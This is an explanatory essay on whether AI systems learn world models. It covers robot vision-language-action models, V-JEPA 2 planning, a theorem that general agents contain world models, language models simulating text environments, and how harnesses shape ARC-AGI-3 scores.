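Other developers mix general text and image tasks into the robot training, as RT-2's developers did, but this does not always work. π0.5 was trained this way and scored only 27% on the diagrams and 10% on text in photographs, although its smaller size may explain part of the gap. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) discusses two more remedies. One is to keep the whole vision-language model fixed and train only an action module, which limits how well the model can adapt to control. The other, which the paper proposes, is to merge the parameters of the original and robot-trained models without further training.

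### Learning from video by predicting representations

Yann LeCun doubts that text carries enough information about the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models at his company AMI. His proposed design, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), learns to predict the activations for missing parts of its input. It can represent that a tree is swaying and leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf, which a network that predicts pixels has to account for.

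V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) presented in *V-JEPA 2*, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the researchers hid parts of each clip x and minimised

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here E is the encoder that processes the visible parts, y is the complete clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, and the predictor P estimates the activations at those positions. The encoder could make this task trivial by giving every clip the same activations. To prevent that, the target encoder Ē is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E, and training does not adjust it directly.

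The researchers then fixed the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, together with the position of the robot's hand in each frame. This predictor estimates how the activations will change after a movement. To use it, they give the robot a picture of the goal. The system tries out 800 possible movements inside the predictor and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

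distance = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where a is a movement, s is the position of the hand, and z and z_goal are the activations for the current picture and the goal. It samples new movements near the best ones, repeats this ten times, makes one movement and starts again with a new picture. Unlike RT-2, it chooses movements by their predicted consequences.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they fine-tuned on the same collection of robot recordings.

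| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Individual scores are imprecise. For example, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, although picking it up requires grasping it. Still, V-JEPA 2 consistently outperformed Octo on the tasks that involve handling objects.

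This does not show that video is a better foundation than text, because Octo learned mainly from robot recordings and does not contain a large vision-language model, and both systems received their goals as pictures instead of words. V-JEPA 2 also needed pictures of the intermediate steps to pick up and place an object. The researchers had to find a suitable camera position by hand, and prediction errors accumulated over longer plans.

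Comparing V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video, is more informative about the value of abstract prediction. In one laboratory, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds even though it tried ten times as many possibilities. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, but Cosmos never succeeded with either.

More recent JEPAs handle physical contact and longer tasks better. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained the representation, the prediction of consequences and the choice of movements together. In planning tests, the success rate on tasks with much physical contact rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7%, and the rate on long tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. Planning was also 32 times faster.

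Video generators have also become a better basis for controlling robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes *world-action models*, which predict future video and robot movements together. One such model, trained on about 500 hours of robot data, made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as leading vision-language-action models. It adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of undirected practice. This suggests that video pretraining helps, but the systems also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

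*VLAFlow* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison by training four versions of one vision-language-action model on about 5,000 hours of robot recordings. One version learned only to produce movements, while the others also learned to do language tasks, to predict future activations, or both. The language tasks helped preserve what the model had learned from text and images, and predicting future activations improved its modelling of the effects of actions. All four versions started from the same vision-language model, so the experiment tests whether prediction adds something to language, not whether prediction could replace language.

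## Predicting consequences and acting on them

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves for both players, but it does not select moves to help either one win. A language model can also predict what a burglar in a story will do next, and describe the locks and guards correctly, without having the burglar's goal. To act on its predictions, a system also has to select the step that makes a particular outcome more likely.

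A planner lists possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, ranks the outcomes by how well they serve the goal, and takes the action whose outcome ranks highest. V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm this way.

Suppose a program has to buy a waterproof jacket from an online shop, and any purchase ends the task. The search results show two jackets. From their short descriptions, the program estimates a 60% chance that jacket A is waterproof and a 50% chance that jacket B is. It can buy one immediately, or it can first open A's page and learn from the full description whether A is waterproof.

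| First step | Second step | Chance of a waterproof jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A | none | 60% |
| Buy B | none | 50% |
| Open A's page | Buy A if it is waterproof, otherwise buy B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% |

A program that compared only immediate purchases would buy A. Looking two steps ahead, it opens the page, because what it finds there will change what it buys. In general, a planner in state s chooses the action a with the highest value of

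Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the best chance of success from s′. After A's page opens, V is 1 if the jacket is waterproof and 0.5 if it is not.

A network trained on records of careful shoppers might also open the page first just because careful shoppers usually do, so this choice alone would not show whether the network had compared any outcomes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. If he was right, imitation and practice might produce a very capable agent with no world model.

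### What capable agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can reconstruct that knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the complete state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another never changes. The agent always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening a drawer, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

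The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer derives from the agent's choices. Then

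|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate's maximum error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7 percentage points for goals of depth 101 and 2 points for goals of depth 1,001.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a sticky drawer opens 30% of the time when a robot pulls it. The robot has to pull it ten times and can choose as its goal either that the drawer opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. Its first action, such as a step to the left or right, shows which goal it has chosen.

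| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

The best agent switches sides at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function, which is a world model in the simulator sense.

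Agents that pursue only immediate goals do not need such a model. To open the drawer with its next action, a robot only has to know that pulling works best, and it would make the same choice whether pulling worked 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always acts optimally.

They also tested the method on an agent in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to it. The reconstruction was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

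*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to environments whose state is partly hidden. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. It can even move at random after its first action, because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes need not know the hidden world.

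The theorem supports weaker conclusions about language models than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes competence at an unusual set of goals. A model that does well at shopping or programming may not be able to choose correctly between bets on a hundred pulls of a drawer. These bets are close to direct questions about probability, so it is not very surprising that an agent must know the probabilities to handle them well. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, which would make the result apply more widely, but they have not proved it.

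The taxi network trained on shortest routes shows why the range of goals matters. It was reliable only on trips without detours, so the theorem does not imply that it had a map.

A language model that met the theorem's conditions might still have a world model with little abstraction. The theorem recovers a table of probabilities for one environment, and that table could consist of thousands of separate entries with no general rule connecting them. It does not require the agent to connect that environment with any other, or to know about rare events. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent plans with it.

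### Language models as simulators

Another way to test whether language models know the consequences of actions is to have them predict those consequences directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World* with five environments where actions and results are both text. For example, an agent might type "open drawer 2", and the language model has to produce the environment's reply.

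The researchers first gave existing models a few examples of each environment. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions per environment, most of them by GPT-4o. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly and was right about whether the task was complete.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Success kept in the real environment |
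|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

Exact matching penalizes open-ended replies that describe the right result in different words. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned Qwen model's score rises to 79% when partial word overlap counts. In the household and science environments, by contrast, the simulator had an advantage because it received a full description of the starting state, including objects the agent could not see. Its near-perfect scores there show that it could track changes, but not that it could infer what was in a closed drawer.

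Small errors could still add up over a long task. To test this, Li and colleagues let seven language-model agents complete tasks inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column of the table divides the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. In household tasks, the replays succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 62% for agents working directly. In web shopping, the rates were 20% and 30%. The Llama simulator did slightly better at shopping, with a ratio of 76%.

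The shop was difficult mainly because the simulator had to invent search results, and the agent's request doesn't determine which products a particular shop stocks. GPT-4o kept 56% of its success at first, but nearly 100% when the researchers started the simulation with real search results. The simulator had therefore learned how the shop works but lacked its catalogue.

The choice of training data mattered here, as it did for the taxi and Othello networks. Weaker agents often took actions that GPT-4o would not have taken, and the simulator predicted the results of those actions less reliably. In the science environment, GPT-4o-mini kept 49% of its success when the simulator was trained only on sessions from GPT-4o, and 81% when the same number of sessions came from four different agents.

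Some evidence also suggests that the environments share structure. A simulator trained on 1,000 sessions from each of several environments usually learned faster and became more accurate than simulators trained on 1,000 sessions from a single environment. The text adventures and the shop benefited most. The improvement could reflect knowledge about objects and procedures that applies across environments, but the combined simulator also had more training data, and some of the gain may come from learning the format of the sessions.

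The simulator also helped agents. In WebShop, a checkout ends the task and cannot be undone, as in the jacket example. Li and colleagues therefore had the agents simulate each checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. The table shows how often the agents bought the right product.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
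| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Most of the gains were small, and more checks did not always help. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the session record, and therefore the agent's behaviour, until the simulation no longer matches the real shop.

Simulated experience could also replace some real experience in training. In the science environment, a small agent learned as much from 1,000 successful simulated sessions as from 1,000 real ones. In other experiments, an agent that first learned to predict the environment's replies succeeded more often, after the same training in choosing actions, than one that had not. Learning to predict directly improved action here, though within a single environment and with training designed for it.

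### Failing to use a simulator

In those experiments, a fixed rule determined when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agents choose when to simulate. They gave nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator that the models could use before any action in the real environment.

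Four of the tasks required a series of actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding an object in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The agents also had plenty of room to improve. For example, GPT-5 solved only 6% of the Sokoban puzzles without the simulator.

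Most models did worse on average with the simulator, and only the GPT-5 family improved. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones, while the Llama models used it most but gained little. Requiring the models to simulate before acting did not reliably help either.

Qian and colleagues traced most of the losses to models simulating the wrong actions, misinterpreting the results, or failing to act suitably on a correct interpretation. For example, a model might simulate only one possible future, although a simulator is meant for comparing several.

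These agents had perfect access to the P(s′ | s, a) term in the planner's formula but were poor at choosing which actions to evaluate and at comparing the results. A good world model is therefore not sufficient for good action, even when the system can use it at no risk. However, the simulator was outside the agents, and a model might make better use of knowledge in its own activations. All nine models are also old now, and their successors do much better at tasks that require planning in unfamiliar environments.

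### Games without instructions

The best evidence of this progress comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the foundation ARC Prize announced in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. People can solve all of the games.

A system's score depends on the levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. A system that finds a solution by chance after thousands of moves therefore gets little credit. The official scores come from a semi-private set of games, separate from the ones anyone can play online.

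ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest standard-harness results. The last column below gives each model's best score, which for the GPT and Gemini models came from a provider adapter.

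| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The model's parameters are the same under both harnesses, so the difference must come from how much of what it has worked out about the game remains available for later moves, not from what it learned in training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved and its history condensed, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

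François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers such settings fair because all users can access them and nobody developed them for this test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses that were built to solve the games or that contain knowledge of their format.

Models that are good at finding rules in examples can still do poorly at these games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82% on the same two tests. At least in these smaller models, finding abstract rules and choosing actions appear to be separate abilities.

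### A learned model, search or code?

A system could solve such games without understanding them, by trying moves until something works. In a preview of the test before its launch, simple programs that took this approach, using graph search and small neural networks, reached 12.58%, while leading language models scored below 1%.

Blind search wastes too many moves to explain the recent scores. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Under the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. More reasoning made the runs cheaper because the model solved the games in fewer moves. It apparently worked out the consequences of moves in its reasoning instead of trying them in the game. That reasoning may include a search through possible moves, but such a search needs a model of the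 game's rules to predict where each move leads.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to record the state of the game and plan its moves. This goes beyond what the taxi networks did, because the model described a new world within a single session and then used that description to reach a goal.

Other systems keep part of their world model in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with openly available parameters. The agent makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It also saves short programs to reuse later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, although nobody had trained its parameters on the test games. Frieder attributes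 the result to many design and training choices together.

Two other results support the importance of the surrounding system. Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's best paper award for a method that lets a language model use code to search the complete history of a game. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running the model inside an agent system called AVO.

Learned knowledge, search and code therefore work together in these systems. The language model proposes rules and decides how to test them, notes and files preserve the rules, and code can apply them exactly. The resulting world model is partly in the network and partly in the text and files around it. This division hardly matters to someone who wants a task done, but it does matter for the claim that training on text produces an integrated model inside the network, because some of the world model's coherence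 may come from a written record that the language model consults before each move.

The games show that leading models can build an accurate model of a small new world, but they don't show that everything the models learned from text forms one connected picture, which is the ability Sutskever's argument describes. Similar games are available online, so developers may have trained newer models on them.

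Researchers have not yet published an intervention on these agents like the one they carried out on Othello-GPT. They could change one rule in an agent's notes, such as which key moves a block, and see whether its later plans change to match. They could then make the same change in the activations and leave the notes alone. If the plans changed with the notes but not with the activations, the agent would be relying mostly on its notes to plan.
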